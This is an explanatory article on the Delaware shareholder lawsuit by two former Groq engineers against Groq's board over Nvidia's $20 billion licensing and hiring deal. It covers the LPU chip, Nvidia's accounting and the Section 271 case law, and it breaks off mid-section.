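# The Former Groq Engineers' Lawsuit Against Groq's Board over the $20 Billion Nvidia Deal

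## The Nvidia deal, the two engineers and their lawsuit

*Serebrin v. Ross* is a shareholder lawsuit in the Delaware Court of Chancery over a $20 billion deal between Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and Groq, a much smaller rival. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay Groq $17 billion for a license to its technology, hired most of its engineers, and provided $3 billion of Nvidia stock for the people who moved. It did not buy the company. Two former Groq engineers, Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, sued Groq's directors in October 2026. They allege that the license and the hiring amounted to a sale of Groq, that the directors should therefore have given shareholders a vote and sought the best price, and that insiders kept billions of dollars that belonged to all shareholders. Groq calls the suit meritless. As of early December 2026 there was no report of a ruling.

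Outsiders know the complaint only through press reports and a summary in the National Law Review by Mogin Law, an outside law firm. The summary is the fullest account, but it isn't neutral. Mogin Law had already written about the antitrust side of the deal and thinks the plaintiffs raise a substantial question of fairness.

### Groq and its chip

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's in-house AI chip, founded Groq in 2016. The company's product was the LPU (language processing unit), a chip designed for fast inference, which means running AI models that have already been trained. Every chatbot answer requires inference. Nvidia's graphics processors handle both training and inference.

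SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) highlights two design choices in Groq's chip, the LPU. The LPU is deterministic, meaning that it controls the timing of its calculations precisely, which avoids the unexpected delays that can upset the order in which calculations finish on a standard processor. It also has several hundred megabytes of SRAM, a kind of memory that sits on the chip itself and is faster than the kind graphics processors rely on. That is only enough to hold a small part of a large language model, so Groq links many LPUs together, using connecting technology it developed to keep their clocks in step. Groq claimed that the LPU could do inference on a tenth of the power that graphics cards need. It sold access to the chips through a cloud service, GroqCloud, and as of July 2025 it reportedly expected $500 million in revenue for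 the year.

In September 2025 Groq raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion, including the new money. The investment firm Disruptive led the round and BlackRock took part, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Fuels Fears of AI Chip Monopoly*. The plaintiffs say that Disruptive, BlackRock, Social Capital and Infinitum are conflicted investors with ties to Groq's board (the affiliated funds).

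### From Christmas Eve to the courthouse

Groq announced the Nvidia deal in a blog post on December 24, 2025. The post described a nonexclusive license, which left Groq free to license the same technology to others. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq would stay independent, with its chief financial officer, Simon Edwards, taking over as chief executive, and GroqCloud would keep running. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that day that Nvidia planned to build Groq's chip design into its future products.

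Accounts of the deal conflicted from the first hours. CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying Groq outright for $20 billion. A source close to the matter then told the news agency AFP that no sale had taken place, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq talent grab* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also told employees in an email obtained by CNBC that Nvidia was adding Groq staff and licensing Groq's technology, but "we are not acquiring Groq as a company." His description matches the paperwork, and the plaintiffs do not need to show otherwise, because they argue that a court should look past the paperwork.

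The $20 billion consists of a $17 billion license fee and $3 billion in Nvidia restricted stock units for Groq staff who moved to Nvidia. Nvidia paid $13 billion of the fee at closing and owed the rest within a year. Restricted stock units are promised shares that an employee receives over time, usually on condition of staying at the company. According to Mogin Law, the deal closed on Christmas Eve, the day it was announced, so outside shareholders had no time to object.

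People in the industry call this arrangement a reverse acquihire, in which a large company takes a startup's technology and key people but leaves the corporate entity behind. Microsoft did such a deal with Inflection AI in 2024. The usual explanation is that these deals avoid the antitrust review that a purchase would bring. The structure also changes how money reaches shareholders. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays them for their shares. Nvidia instead paid the license fee to Groq, leaving Groq's board to decide when and how to pass the money on. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported four days after the announcement that shareholders would receive large payouts even though no equity was changing hands.

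Most of the post-announcement events that the plaintiffs object to happened in 2026. They say that Groq distributed the license proceeds and converted the original corporation, Groq Inc., into a limited liability company, Groq LLC. In the buyout, minority shareholders received cash for their shares and kept no stake in Groq LLC. According to the plaintiffs' account, as reported by the Israeli business daily Globes, shareholders did not get a vote until months after the board had signed with Nvidia. Groq raised $650 million in June. In August it announced another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia among the expected investors. The plaintiffs say that valuation came about eight weeks after the minority shareholders were bought out.

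In January the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine deals of this type. In February some senators labeled the Groq deal a reverse acquihire, and Senators Warren and Blumenthal also sent Nvidia a letter about it. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry soon after the deal was announced and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia said publicly that the Groq story showed the American system working as designed. The inquiry and the lawsuit both concern whether the deal was really an acquisition, but antitrust law protects competition in the chip market, and the fines the Justice Department could seek would not compensate Groq's shareholders.

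Serebrin and Rubin filed their complaint under seal on October 2, 2026. It became public on October 5, and most press coverage appeared that day and the next.

### Who is suing whom

Both plaintiffs left Groq before the Nvidia deal but still held shares when the board signed it, according to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese digest of stories in CNBC and the Financial Times. They were therefore not among the employees who could move to Nvidia. 金融界 describes them as still holding shares, while Rutz (2026), in *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, calls them former stockholders. Rutz is probably right, because that description fits both the buyout and the damages they want, which Globes describes as the gap between what they received for their shares and what the shares were worth.

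Globes also names one of their lawyers, Anat Alon-Beck, an Israeli law professor with posts at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and at Harvard, who has published research on shareholder rights and corporate governance.

The case, C.A. No. 2026-1291-LWW, is in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes and decides them without juries. The suffix LWW marks the cases of Vice Chancellor Lori Will. In March 2026 she dismissed claims against the directors of the financial firm B. Riley, as Ram (2026) recounts in *What B. Riley Dismissal Teaches About Governance Litigation*. The facts there were different, and the dismissal does not indicate how this case will go.

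Accounts of the defendants vary. Mogin Law lists Groq's directors, its officers and the successor entity, which would be Groq LLC. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* mentions the former board and Ross. Rutz lists the directors and one former officer. All three accounts include the directors, and Ross is also a defendant, as the case name shows. The only real doubt is how many officers the plaintiffs sued. Groq LLC may be included partly as a formality, since a suit on a company's behalf normally names the company as a nominal defendant.

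The affiliated funds are not defendants, as Tom's Hardware states, although the plaintiffs accuse them of profiting from the buyout. Nvidia is almost certainly not a defendant either. A Korean report, 권 (2026), *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"*, says the engineers are suing "Nvidia and others", but it relies on the same CNBC and Financial Times coverage as the rest of the press, and none of the more detailed accounts names Nvidia as a defendant. This is most likely a slip in a story that was mainly about Nvidia. The better accounts describe the suit as a dispute inside Groq, in which the plaintiffs accuse the people who ran the company of a breach of duty.

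### Shares, options and the duties of directors

Startups usually have two classes of shares. Investors buy preferred stock, which typically entitles them to get their money back before anyone else when the company is sold, and often gives them a say in who sits on the board. Founders and employees hold common stock and split whatever is left. Suppose investors put $100 million into a startup for preferred stock that they can exchange for 20% of the common. If the company sells for $150 million, the investors take their $100 million first and the common holders split the remaining $50 million. If it sells for $1 billion, the investors exchange their shares for common stock and receive $200 million, the same price per share as everyone else.

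Groq looks like the second case. The license fee alone was about two and a half times the company's September valuation, so on ordinary terms even the latest investors would have done better sharing equally with the common holders than asking for their money back. This inference is based on the size of the numbers, not on Groq's charter. If it holds, the dispute has little to do with the usual priority of preferred over common stock. The plaintiffs mostly object to value that insiders received outside their shares, such as jobs at Nvidia, Nvidia stock, and the right to stay invested in Groq LLC.

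Employees often start with options rather than shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so it is worth something if the share price rises. Employees earn their options over several years, which is called vesting, and normally lose any unvested options when they leave. A board can accelerate vesting so that unvested options become the employee's immediately. According to Mogin Law, the plaintiffs allege that insiders at Groq got acceleration while rank-and-file employees lost their unvested options.

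That is hard to reconcile with some of the early reporting. Sources close to the deal told Axios that about 90% of employees would go to Nvidia, receiving cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock in place of their unvested ones. The sources said those who stayed would be paid for their vested shares and get a stake in the continuing company. The cancelled options may have belonged to people who stayed, or the terms may have changed after December. Serebrin and Rubin had already left, so they would ordinarily have had no unvested equity to lose or accelerate.

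Directors and officers owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests, or those of a fund they work for, ahead of the shareholders'. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors acted properly and do not ordinarily ask whether they made the best decision. A shareholder who wants closer review has to give the court a reason for it.

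A June 2026 ruling shows how much protection this gives. A shareholder in a biotech company sued after the company abandoned a plan to go public. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) explains that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, dismissed the suit. A committee with no personal stake had already postponed the offering before the conduct at issue. The company's charter also shielded its directors, so the shareholder needed more than disagreement with the board. The suit had to present facts suggesting that each director had acted in bad faith, and it did not.

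Serebrin and Rubin will therefore need to show more than that Groq could have got a better deal. They also allege that Groq had no independent committee and that the two executives who negotiated with Nvidia were discussing their own jobs there at the same time. If those allegations are true, this is a loyalty case, and the presumption in the board's favor becomes much easier to overcome.

The suit combines class and derivative claims. In a class claim, shareholders sue over harm done to themselves, and any money goes to them. Serebrin and Rubin want to represent Groq's other outside shareholders as well as themselves, which requires the court's approval, so the class action is only proposed for now. In a derivative claim, a shareholder sues on the corporation's behalf when its directors will not, typically because they are the ones accused. Any money recovered normally goes to the corporation.

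Delaware courts distinguish direct from derivative claims by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. Losing a vote or receiving a low buyout price harms shareholders directly. A needless tax bill harms the company, and it harms shareholders only by making the company poorer. The distinction could matter a good deal here because Groq LLC, the corporation's successor, now belongs to the investors who stayed. Money recovered by Groq LLC would not benefit former shareholders who no longer own a stake in it.

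### What the plaintiffs allege, and Groq's reply

The table lists the main allegations as Mogin Law describes them in the National Law Review. A market check tests whether another buyer would pay more. A warrant is a right, usually held by an investor, to buy shares later at a set price.

| Subject | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|
| Shareholder vote | The board disposed of substantially all of Groq's assets without the advance vote that Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law requires. |
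| Search for a better price | The board held no auction and made no meaningful market check before signing. It approached 36 other parties only after Nvidia had the license and the right to hire the engineers. |
| Conflicts of interest | Ross and Madra negotiated with Nvidia while discussing their own pay there. The affiliated funds received warrants, financing rights and seats in Groq LLC. |
| Stock pool | Part of the $3 billion was really payment for Groq's working engineering organization, so all shareholders should have shared in it. |
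| Tax | Structuring the deal as a license cost about $3.5 billion through double taxation. |
| Buyout | The price for minority shareholders put little or no value on the business that remained. |

Some of the facts behind these claims are not seriously disputed. Nvidia's annual report confirms the license fee, and Groq announced that Ross and Madra were leaving for Nvidia. But the public has only one side's account of the negotiations and of how the board arrived at the buyout price.

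Groq told CNBC that the suit is "meritless" and that the license had "delivered exceptional value for Groq, our investors, and our employees." It intends to fight the case, according to 권. The claim about value has some basis, because few investors who bought in at a $6.9 billion valuation would complain about a $17 billion payment three months later. But a high total does not resolve objections about how insiders divided it or whether anyone asked the other shareholders first.

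By early December 2026 the press had reported no answer from the defendants, no motion to dismiss and no amended complaint, though the court's docket may hold unreported filings. *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math* (Dubin, 2026), a legal commentary published on November 4, is one of the latest items on the case. The usual next step in a case like this is a motion to dismiss, on which the judge generally takes the plaintiffs' well-pleaded facts as true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy. The plaintiffs concede that "no Delaware decision has directly answered the question this case raises."

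## What Nvidia received from Groq, and what Groq kept

The plaintiffs' legal theory depends on the factual claim that Nvidia got Groq's chip technology and the people able to develop it further. What the two companies have published since the deal mostly supports that claim. How much Groq still had afterwards is less clear, because a company that grants a nonexclusive license also keeps the technology.

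Mogin Law's summary of the complaint, in the National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq's "It's Really Not a Merger" Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit*, describes three coordinated steps: Groq licensed its LPU technology to Nvidia, Groq allowed Nvidia to recruit its workforce, and Nvidia hired the engineers. Each step can happen without a company being sold, but the plaintiffs want the court to treat all three as one transaction.

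### The license

Suppose Groq has a patent on a method for synchronizing chips. A nonexclusive license lets Nvidia build chips that use the method without being sued by Groq. Groq keeps the patent and can also license it to AMD. An exclusive license would have prevented Groq from licensing the method to AMD, and the deal would look much more like a transfer of the technology.

Groq's announcement referred only to "inference technology", which SiliconANGLE took to mean the LPU. The chip analyst Ian Cutress (2025) read it the same way on Christmas Eve, writing that Nvidia could use Groq's hardware and architecture while Groq would hold the intellectual property. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) later confirmed that the nonexclusive license covers Groq's "language processing unit technology".

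Groq probably still owns its patents. Both companies call the agreement a license, and Nvidia did so in a filing where a false statement would carry legal penalties. But neither company has published the contract, and calling the license "nonexclusive" leaves many of its terms open. A nonexclusive license can last forever and cover every future product. It can also come with side promises, such as the owner agreeing not to license certain competitors. It may or may not entitle Groq to Nvidia's improvements.

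In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in March, Senators Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia who would own the LPU intellectual property and whether other companies could still license the designs. They requested answers by April 3, and none has become public. The evidence for Groq's right to license others is therefore the companies' own description, and no outside source has confirmed the limits of that right.

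Alex Davis, the head of Disruptive, described the deal in much broader terms, saying that Nvidia was getting all of Groq's assets except its cloud business, according to CNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*. Disruptive had invested more than half a billion dollars in Groq, which Davis now chairs. His remark is very helpful to the plaintiffs. The senators quoted it but left out the exception for the cloud business. However, Davis was an investor talking to a reporter, and his description doesn't fit well with Nvidia's filing, in which Nvidia states that it purchased no customer contracts, existing products or equity interests. A judge would give the contract far more weight than the remark, which is better evidence of how people close to the deal understood it.

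The senators also argued that even if other companies can license the LPU, the license is worth less to them now that the key engineers work for Nvidia. This seems right, because a chip design needs constant work, such as adapting it to a new manufacturing process or writing software so that new AI models run on it. A rival taking a license in 2026 would get the existing designs but would have to find its own people to improve them. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, put the point more bluntly on the day of the announcement, suggesting that a nonexclusive license "may keep the fiction of competition alive", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia, joining Big Tech deal spree, to license Groq technology, hire executives*.

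As of early December 2026, there was no report of any other company taking a license. The plaintiffs also say none of the 36 parties Groq approached after the deal made a compelling offer for what remained. That fits the senators' argument, although buyers might have turned Groq down for many other reasons.

The defendants could naturally reply that a right still exists even if nobody has used it yet. The Next Web makes a similar point about the antitrust inquiry, which it says is harder for the government because a nonexclusive license does not transfer control.

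### The release and the hiring

The release is the least documented of the three steps. Mogin Law reports that Nvidia obtained a release allowing it to recruit Groq's workforce, but the release's wording isn't public. In its annual report, Nvidia says only that it "hired certain Groq employees".

A release from Groq would remove most of the risk that Groq would sue Nvidia for hiring Groq's chip team. Any engineer could have resigned and joined Nvidia without one, because California, where Groq was based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. But engineers normally sign confidentiality agreements with their employer, and companies in deal talks often promise not to recruit each other's staff. If Nvidia had hired the team without a release, Groq might have sued it for taking trade secrets or raiding the company.

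A release could matter a lot to the plaintiffs. The defendants can say that Groq's engineers simply chose a new employer, since a corporation doesn't own its employees and can't sell them. But a release gives up legal claims that belong to the company. If the board granted one as part of the deal, the plaintiffs can point to something that Groq itself handed over in connection with the staff. The defendants might answer that the release was worth little, given how free the engineers were to leave, although Nvidia apparently thought it worth asking for.

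The hiring and the license were also linked from the start, and Groq has not presented the departures as a coincidence. Its announcement, reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025), said the departing staff would join Nvidia to help advance and scale the licensed technology.

It is less clear how many people moved. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs say Nvidia hired "nearly all" of Groq's engineers, as many as 200. Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces după acordul de 20 de miliarde*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, gives the same number. Axios had earlier reported about 90% of employees. Goldman (2026), in *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups*, wrote that Nvidia was bringing over "most of" Groq's team. Nvidia's phrase, "certain Groq employees", is consistent with all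 of these accounts.

The 200 and the 90% are compatible because they count different people at different times. Axios's 90% was what its sources expected in December, and it covered all staff, including people in sales or finance. The plaintiffs are counting engineers, ten months later, and their phrase "as many as" suggests that 200 is an upper estimate. If those 200 engineers were the whole 90%, Groq would have had only about 220 employees, leaving some 20 to run an international cloud service, which seems too few. More likely, a fair number of non-engineers also moved, or the 90% was too high. The senators asked Nvidia for the exact percentage, but again there has been no public answer.

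Which engineers left matters more than how many. Groq still has engineers, and Groq (2026) says it believes they are the only team in the world with hands-on experience operating LPUs at scale. But operating LPUs is a different job from designing the next one. Nobody has publicly disputed that most of the designers went to Nvidia, and Groq's next moves suggest that they did.

### What Nvidia wrote in its accounts

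As a public company, Nvidia had to tell its shareholders what it got for $17 billion. Its one-paragraph note on Groq is the best public evidence on the subject. Nvidia wrote the note months before the lawsuit, and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, signed off on the accounts.

Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and still owed $4 billion, which includes imputed interest, the part of a delayed payment that accountants treat as interest. Nvidia recorded the whole fee as $2.5 billion of developed technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill. These total $16.9 billion, slightly less than the $17 billion in payments, presumably because of the imputed interest and rounding. These figures exclude the $3 billion stock pool.

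Goodwill is the part of the price left after the buyer subtracts everything it can identify and value separately. It can include the benefit of combining two product lines, or any overpayment. Nvidia says its Groq goodwill is "primarily attributable to the workforce and future development of the licensed technology", but doesn't say how much comes from each.

Nvidia didn't list the workforce as a separate asset because American accounting rules don't allow it when a company buys a business. To be listed separately, an intangible asset has to rest on a contract or other legal right, or be something the buyer could sell on its own. A technology license qualifies, but a team of engineers doesn't, because the buyer can't sell the team and its members can resign. The rules specifically require buyers to include an assembled workforce in goodwill, however valuable it is.

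Nvidia recorded goodwill from the deal, which a buyer does only when it accounts for a deal as the purchase of a business. Nvidia explains elsewhere in its report that it first checks whether substantially all of the value it acquired lies in one asset or a group of similar ones. If so, it records an asset purchase, which produces no goodwill. The Groq technology made up about 15% of the total, far short of substantially all. Nvidia must therefore have concluded that it had acquired a business in the accounting sense, which roughly means a set of resources and working processes able to produce something. Groq now accounts for around 70% of all the goodwill on Nvidia's balance sheet.

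Nvidia's table of intangible assets is consistent with this. The line for patents and licensed technology grew by only $79 million over the year, while the one for acquisition-related assets grew by almost $2.8 billion, so the $2.5 billion of Groq technology can only be in the second. However, Nvidia lists the $13 billion in its cash-flow statement as "Groq, Inc.", on a separate line from "Acquisitions".

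The $14.4 billion of goodwill probably includes some of the value of Groq's existing technology. Nvidia valued the technology by estimating what it would cost to recreate, not what it will earn. Groq had raised about $3.3 billion in venture capital in its history, according to Axios, so an estimate based on development costs was always likely to be near $2.5 billion. If the design lets Nvidia sell a new kind of product years earlier than it otherwise could, most of that benefit is counted as goodwill. Tom's Hardware notes that the goodwill is about 5.8 times the technology figure, but it goes a bit too far in concluding that Nvidia valued the team and future development far above the design itself.

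Either way, the note supports the plaintiffs' claim that Nvidia was paying for much more than permission to use some patents. It doesn't establish whether Groq sold an asset, because Nvidia's accountants assessed what Nvidia had gained, while the vote requirement in Delaware's statute depends on what Groq disposed of.

What Nvidia received and what Groq gave up can differ a lot in value. If a hotel chain pays a restaurant for its recipes and hires its cooks, the chain may have everything it needs to run a restaurant. The restaurant's owner still has the dining room, the regular customers and the recipes, and never owned the cooks. The recipes may also be worth more to the chain, which can serve the dishes in a thousand hotels. Similarly, Nvidia's $14.4 billion of goodwill doesn't mean that Groq gave up something worth that much to Groq.

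### From Groq's chip to Nvidia's rack

On March 16, 2026, twelve weeks after the deal, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, which uses Groq's technology in a rack of LPUs that works alongside Nvidia's graphics processors. In its highlights from the event, Nvidia (2026) lists the LPU as one of seven chips in its new Vera Rubin system.

Tom's Hardware reports that the new chip, called the LP30, has 500 megabytes of on-chip SRAM and is made with Samsung's 4-nanometer process. One LPX rack holds 256 of these chips, for a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM. The rack handles decoding, the stage in which a language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. For every piece, the hardware has to read through the model's parameters again, so speed depends heavily on how fast it can read memory. Groq's chips read memory unusually fast, at 150 terabytes per second for each LP30 and about 40,000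 for the whole rack. Nvidia's graphics processors, in a neighboring rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, handle the rest of the work.

A chip like this takes longer than twelve weeks to design. Tom's Hardware thinks the LP30 is the next-generation LPU that Groq put on its roadmap in August 2023, which was also meant for a 4-nanometer Samsung process. If so, Nvidia received a design that Groq had been working on for more than two years. Nvidia's statement that it bought no "existing products" would then be less of an obstacle for the plaintiffs, since a chip that Groq had not yet launched is arguably not an existing product.

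By August the LPX racks were in full production, according to Nvidia's results for the second quarter of fiscal 2027. Igor Arsovski, formerly Groq's chief architect and now a vice president of hardware at Nvidia, presented the LPX at Hot Chips, the chip industry's annual technical conference, and referred to "the Groq team that's now integrated into the Nvidia group". Nvidia's roadmap includes two successors, the LP35 and the LP40. This work is the "future development of the licensed technology" for which Nvidia booked goodwill, and former Groq employees are presumably doing much of it.

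The Financial Times, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, reported that Groq had "pivoted entirely to AI cloud computing, dropping its chip design efforts". An early Techzine article, *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it*, had said not to expect any more chip designs from Groq. Groq now plans to fill its data centers with LPX racks bought from Nvidia, which use the next generation of the LPU, the chip Groq invented.

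In its June 2026 funding announcement, Groq presented the move to the cloud as a strategic choice that the board and the lead investors, Disruptive and Infinitum, had worked out with management after the deal. If that is accurate, the license left Groq free to keep designing chips, and it later decided not to. The plaintiffs would say Groq had nothing to decide once the designers had left. Their version seems more plausible, given how quickly the change happened and how hard it would be to rebuild a chip team. If the directors already expected in December 2025 that chip design would end, their internal papers from that month would probably show it, and the defendants would have trouble calling the decision separate from the deal.

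### The business that stayed

Groq kept its customer contracts, which Nvidia did not buy, and GroqCloud. In June 2026 Groq said it was running 13 data centers in North America, Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. It said it had more than five million developer users and that its customers consumed trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) every week. It expects to expand from 54 megawatts of power to about 200 in 2027. These figures come from Groq's own announcements, which were meant to impress investors and customers, but there is no particular reason to doubt that the business is real.

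Groq also has new managers. By June, Adam Winter had replaced Simon Edwards as chief executive. The three executives Groq brought in from outside that summer came from data centers and business software. Their careers, as Groq described them, included no chip design, as one would expect at a cloud company.

Globes reports the plaintiffs as saying that no other significant asset remained at Groq after most of its engineers and managers left. That claim is hard to accept as stated, because investors put $650 million into the remaining company in June. The plaintiffs also cite the $3.5 billion valuation from August to argue that the buyout price was too low, and that argument depends on the remaining business having value. Mogin Law's wording, that the deal left Groq with cash, liabilities and "little meaningful semiconductor business", is easier to defend and matches the public record fairly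 well.

Groq also lost a prospective customer. OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some of its inference work, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal, according to a Reuters report that the senators cite in their letter. OpenAI then agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. The talks with Groq might not have led to a contract, but they suggest that in late 2025 Groq still had a chance of becoming a serious chip supplier.

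Groq's current business depends heavily on Nvidia. In August it joined Nvidia's partner program for cloud companies, and Nvidia was expected to invest in its latest funding round. Groq's main selling point is its experience with LPUs, which other cloud companies will soon start to gain. Nvidia said that Nebius, one of Groq's rivals, was the first AI cloud to adopt the LPX and would have the racks online before the end of 2026.

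## The claim that shareholders should have voted first

Delaware law leaves most business decisions to a company's directors. Groq's board could ordinarily license a patent, give up a legal claim or let an engineer leave without asking shareholders. But Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a vote when a company disposes of substantially all of its assets, and Serebrin and Rubin say the Nvidia deal, taken as a whole, did that.

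### What Section 271 requires

The Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure* (2025), in its current text, lets a board "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of the corporation's assets, including goodwill, if the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock authorize it. The company must give at least 20 days' notice of the meeting, and the notice must state what the vote is about. Because the majority is of all voting shares, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a company has 100 million voting shares and the holders of 70 million turn up, the board needs more than 50 million votes in favor, not just a majority of the 70 million.

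The law was first passed to make such sales easier. Under the older common law, a company needed every shareholder's consent to sell its whole business, so a single shareholder could block the sale. According to an opinion in the Stream TV litigation, published by Delaware Courts, the legislature passed the first version of the statute in 1917 to make clear that a solvent company's directors could sell everything with shareholder approval. The legislature added the words "substantially all" in 1967. Vice Chancellor Strine (2004) writes in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc* that the addition was meant to stop companies from avoiding the vote by keeping a few unimportant assets.

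Section 271 gives outside shareholders limited protection. Insiders can vote their shares even if they gain personally from the sale. Shareholders don't always have to hold a meeting, because Section 228 of the same law lets them act by signing written consents unless the company's charter forbids it. In a startup where founders and funds hold most of the voting stock, a board can sometimes collect enough signatures in a day.

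Groq's list of shareholders is not public. If Ross, the other executives and the affiliated funds held most of the votes, the defendants can argue that a full shareholder vote would not have changed the outcome. The plaintiffs could answer that a meeting would have given outside shareholders, and perhaps rival chipmakers, 20 days to react. That answer is weaker if the board could have obtained approval by written consent, because it could then have told the other shareholders afterwards.

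Shareholders have to approve the sale before it closes, though not necessarily before the board signs. Boards commonly sign a contract that depends on shareholder approval, hold the vote and then close. If Groq signed and closed on Christmas Eve, according to Mogin Law's summary in the National Law Review, it left no time for a vote between the two.

In the language of the leading case, a sale that needed a shareholder vote and didn't get one is beyond the board's power. Shareholders who find out early enough can ask a judge to stop the sale until they have voted. After closing, a judge can in principle reverse it, but Chancellor Quillen (1974), in *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc*, expected that to be very difficult because of the taxes, reorganizations and investment decisions that follow a sale. Reversing the Groq deal would be harder still because Groq's technology is already in an Nvidia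 product in full production, so money is a more realistic remedy.

### The Gimbel test

Signal, a conglomerate, had agreed to sell its oil and gas subsidiary to Burmah Oil for more than $480 million. A shareholder sued before the closing and demanded a vote. Quillen held that a sale requires a shareholder vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose.

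The quantitative half of the test uses figures such as the share of assets, revenue and profit that the company is selling. The qualitative half concerns whether the company can still carry on the business its shareholders invested in. Judges have since applied the test to closer cases, including *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), which Chancellor Marvel decided for the shareholder.

| Case | Business the company was selling | Share of assets | Share of revenue | Vote needed? |
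|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gimbel (1974) | Signal's oil and gas subsidiary | 26% (41% of net worth) | About 15% | No |
| Katz (1981) | Plant Industries' Canadian steel-drum business | 51% | About 45% | Yes |
| Hollinger (2004) | Hollinger International's Telegraph newspaper group | 56–57% by bid prices, 36% by book value | 49% | No |

Gimbel was the easiest of these cases. Signal also made trucks and aerospace equipment, and it had been buying and selling businesses since 1952. Even at the $761 million that the shareholder's expert estimated, the oil properties made up less than half of the company. Quillen contrasted Signal with a single-business company that sells "the entire means of operating its business" in one transaction.

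The Delaware Supreme Court's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (1974) records that the Chancellor was still prepared to halt the sale if the shareholder put up $25 million as security, because he had doubts about the price. A shareholder can therefore lose the argument that a vote was required and still have a serious complaint about how the board handled the sale.

In Katz, Plant Industries' Canadian business had supplied all of the company's profit in the two years before the proposed sale, while its American businesses lost money. Management wanted to sell the Canadian business and start making plastic drums instead of steel ones. Marvel considered this a radical departure from what the company had done successfully, and he blocked the sale until shareholders approved it.

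Strine was much less willing to require a vote. He read "substantially all" as "essentially everything" and rejected the idea that judges had turned it into "approximately half". Hollinger International was selling the Telegraph group for $1.2 billion but keeping a group of Chicago newspapers that had drawn a $950 million bid and earned more than the Telegraph group in 2003. The Telegraph's greater prestige made no difference, because the statute protects investors' economic interests.

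It is odd that Plant Industries needed a vote to sell 51% when Hollinger International didn't need one to sell 56%. Strine admitted that some earlier decisions had strayed from the statute's words, and Katz is an obvious candidate. But the businesses each company kept also explain much of the difference. Hollinger International still had a profitable business of the same kind as the one it sold, whereas Plant Industries had loss-making businesses and a plan.

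Even a sale of most of a company's assets may not require a shareholder vote. The law firm Faegre Drinker cites Oberly v. Kirby (1991), in which Delaware's Supreme Court required no vote for a sale of 80% of a company's assets. The company existed to hold and sell investments for charity, so selling them was its normal business.

More recently, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the cybersecurity company Mandiant's sale of what the plaintiff called its "crown jewel" division. *What Constitutes a Sale of “All or Substantially All” of a Company’s Assets* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes that ruling as consistent with precedent. But *Del. Chancery Addresses “Substantially All” Issue in Asset Deal Challenge* (2023), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, finds "a great deal of play" in the test. Groq's directors can't have been certain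 how a judge would apply the test to their deal, but they would have known that shareholders usually lose these cases.

### Whether a nonexclusive license is a sale

Before any of these percentages matter, the plaintiffs must show that Section 271 applies to the deal. The statute covers a sale, lease or exchange, and doesn't mention licenses. In Gimbel, Katz and Hollinger, nobody doubted that the business would change owners, but Groq says it kept its technology.

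Keeping title can't be a complete defense, because the statute covers leases, and an owner who leases out a building keeps title to it. If Groq had given Nvidia an exclusive license to all its chip designs for 20 years, that license would have closely resembled a lease. Groq would still have owned the designs but been unable to use them or earn anything more from them.

A nonexclusive license is harder to compare to a lease, because a tenant can normally keep the landlord out of the building, while Nvidia's license doesn't stop Groq from using its own designs. In patent law, a nonexclusive license is little more than a promise not to sue. On this view, Groq gave Nvidia permission to use its designs without giving up an asset.

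The plaintiffs respond to this by combining the license with the release and the hiring. Mogin Law describes the license as "nominally nonexclusive", which suggests that they share the senators' view of what Groq's rights are worth without the engineers. Even if that view is right, it is less clear that it makes the license a sale, since a patent doesn't change owners when its inventor takes another job.

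The contract could settle much of this. The deal would look more like a sale if Groq also promised not to license its technology to Nvidia's main competitors. If the contract left Groq free to sign the same deal with AMD immediately, the plaintiffs' statutory claim would be weak, however few engineers remained.

### Whether engineers can be corporate assets

Groq's engineers were at-will employees who could resign at any time, so the engineers themselves are very unlikely to count as assets under Section 271.

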